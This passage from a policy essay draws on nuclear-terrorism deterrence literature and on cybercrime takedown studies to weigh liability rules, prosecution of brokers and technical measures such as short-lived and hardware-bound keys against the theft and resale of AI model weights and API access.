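As in Lindsay's account, attribution succeeded more often when more was at stake. Lieber and Press argue in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that investigators who had identified a terrorist group could easily trace its sponsor, because few states sponsor terrorists and most groups have only one or two sponsors. They add that a state would trust only a group it had worked with for years with a bomb. They think ordinary intelligence work, such as phone intercepts and tips from allies, contributes more to attribution than laboratory analysis of nuclear material.

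Little of this carries over to stolen AI access. Brokers sell to strangers, so identifying the user doesn't narrow down the supplier as much. Terrorist groups often want credit for their attacks, but fraudsters don't. Most misuse of a stolen model would also fall at the low end of the scale, where even terrorist attacks went unattributed more often than not.

Lieber and Press were writing about deliberate transfers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepted their conclusion but called the scenario far-fetched, and considered terrorists more likely to steal material and build a bomb themselves. Allison's *Nuclear Accountability* (2005) had already pointed out that a government under attack would first have to find out whether somebody had sold the weapon or stolen it, and that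 the material might have come from American stockpiles.

*Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) makes a harsher proposal that also covers theft. It calls for a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against any state whose poorly guarded material ended up in a terrorist's bomb. It argues that terrorists are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, whereas a careless government can be located and has something to lose.

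Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, made the best case against threatening governments with retaliation for nuclear theft. A government that expects punishment for losing a bomb will keep the loss quiet when other countries could help recover it. It will also be less willing to let foreign experts inspect its stores, because what they learn could later help trace a bomb to it. Levi also argued that Russia and Pakistan faced terrorists of their own, and that the prospect of a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad gave them a better reason to guard their material than any American threat. He wanted the United States to rule out retaliation for theft and press for better security in other ways, such as making arms sales depend on it.

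Levi made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might deliberately sell. He doubted anyone could ever prove whether they had authorised a particular transfer, so he would have threatened retaliation either way.

Levi's objection is even stronger for model weights. An audit may reveal that uranium is missing, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has all of them, so its own security logs may contain the only evidence of the theft. If the developer or its government had to answer for every later misuse, it would have a powerful reason not to check those logs, or not to disclose what it found.

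Copying also makes the source harder to identify. Suppose an intelligence service buys weights from an insider, and a criminal gang later steals the service's copy. A fingerprint would show which developer made the model but not that the gang's copy came from the service, since the two files are identical. Even if investigators traced the copy to the service, the service would be both a buyer of stolen goods and a victim of theft.

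The rule can also fall on the country that proposes it. The United States would have had to answer for WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used an exploit stolen from the NSA. Many leading AI developers are American as well. (The existing law of state responsibility wouldn't support such a broad rule anyway.)

The liability also never ends. The holders of a leaked model can misuse it for years, unlike a bomb, which a terrorist can set off only once. If the source is answerable for all of that misuse, it can't reduce its liability after the first leak by behaving better.

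A narrower rule avoids most of these difficulties. A party that knowingly sells stolen weights or credentials could be held responsible for what its own customers do, because it chose to deal with them. Victims of theft would have to maintain good security and report promptly, but would not be punished for a stranger's crimes.

### Punishing each party for its own part

Prosecutors could also charge each party in the chain only for its own part, since they can convict any one of them without proving what the others did.

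The worked example shows a drawback of this approach. If investigators can reach the thief only through the theft, the chance of tracing is 0.3, and the penalty has to be equivalent to more than $3.3 million to outweigh a gain of $1 million. Legislators can lengthen sentences, but criminologists generally find that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. It would probably be better to spend money on raising the chance of tracing, for example by keeping better access logs.

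The broker is the most promising target. A thief may steal once, but a broker has to advertise, take payments and keep his service running, and each customer gives investigators another way to find him. If each customer's misuse had an independent 1% chance of leading back to the broker, the chance that at least one of 200 customers would expose him is about 87%.

Pressure on the broker affects the thief through the price. A broker who fears arrest will want a bigger margin, so he will pay the thief less. In the example, a thief who sells one copy gives up once his price drops below $740,000, even though his own chance of getting caught hasn't changed.

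But brokers are often beyond the reach of the courts that would try them. Three of the four men Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case apparently live in Iran, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and the United States responded to the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero with sanctions rather than an arrest. Finding a broker's server 87% of the time deters him very little if his government ignores the result. He may also have planned for losses, as sellers who replace blocked accounts for free evidently do.

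### What takedowns have achieved

When the police can't arrest a broker, they or a company like Microsoft can seize his websites. One such operation targeted Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam that sold about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, by Microsoft's count. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

That is a large effect, and it is relevant to AI access because relays also depend on false accounts. But the figure is Microsoft's own, and Microsoft doesn't say how long the reduction lasted. It also covers only Microsoft accounts, so it wouldn't show whether the sellers had switched to another company's accounts.

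Microsoft's figures for Lumma Stealer, a program that criminals rent to steal passwords, measure the size of the problem and of the company's response, but not how much theft the response prevented. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between March and May 2025 and seized about 2,300 web domains. It describes the disruption as "ongoing" and has added Lumma to an automated programme meant to stop it from re-forming.

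Outside measurements of Lumma were less encouraging. The security company Trend Micro reported in July 2025 that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to roughly its usual level within weeks of the May takedown. Lumma did decline that autumn, after somebody published what they claimed were the personal details of its main operators. Trend Micro found that customers were moving to rival programs, including StealC, which Microsoft sued over the following June. (Trend Micro sells protection against such programs, but it had no obvious reason to make Microsoft's operation look bad.)

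Researchers have more closely studied a similar market, that for "booters", websites that rent out attacks which flood a victim's site with traffic, often for a few dollars. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier and colleagues (2019) analysed five years of attack records and found that a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Takedowns of single booters had shorter effects, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

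*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. But the revived sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. The drop in attacks lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures in 2023 had very little effect. Both studies suggest that users can find another supplier fairly quickly.

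Dark-web drug markets show the same thing from the sellers' side. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) examined Operation Onymous, in which police closed many such markets in November 2014. Many dealers quit, but others adapted, and prices didn't rise. If the operation had made drugs much scarcer or selling them much riskier, prices should have gone up.

None of these studies covers hijacked AI access, and that market could recover faster or slower than the ones they cover. Recovery could be slower because a broker needs a supply of working keys as well as a website, and providers can cut off the keys. But much of the broker's software is free to download, and customers have many other sellers.

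Microsoft claims its case against Storm-2139 had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the group's members. Its evidence is that they panicked and blamed one another. That shows they were frightened in January 2025, but it doesn't show that they stopped or that anyone else was deterred. By the following January, silver.inc was openly advertising on Discord and Telegram. Still, frightened members sent Microsoft's lawyers names and links, so fear may help attribution more than deterrence.

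Police can sometimes learn more from a market by running it than by closing it. In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a dark-web drug market, and operated it for about a month. When American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay, many AlphaBay customers moved to Hansa, and the police collected around 10,000 buyers' addresses. Displacement usually undermines a takedown, but here it helped the police. A seized AI broker could be even more valuable, because its records might show who supplied each key and who used it, but the police would have to let some crimes continue while they watched.

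### Making stolen access less useful

Deterrence by denial means discouraging theft by making it less likely to be profitable, whether or not anyone can trace the thief. A key that expires after an hour is hard to put into a pool and rent out by the month. It won't stop a thief who acts within minutes, as the strangers who tested leaked Amazon keys often did, but it limits the damage. In the theft that supplied Jet Night, an intruder ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours. At a steady rate, a one-hour key would have cut the bill to about an eighth, unless the intruder could obtain new keys. A hardware-bound credential offers more protection because it relies on a secret that never leaves a chip in the customer's computer, so a copied password or token doesn't work anywhere else. The thief would have to keep control of that computer and send every request through it, which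 gives the owner a better chance of noticing and leaves a broker much less to sell. Neither measure protects weights that a thief has already copied.
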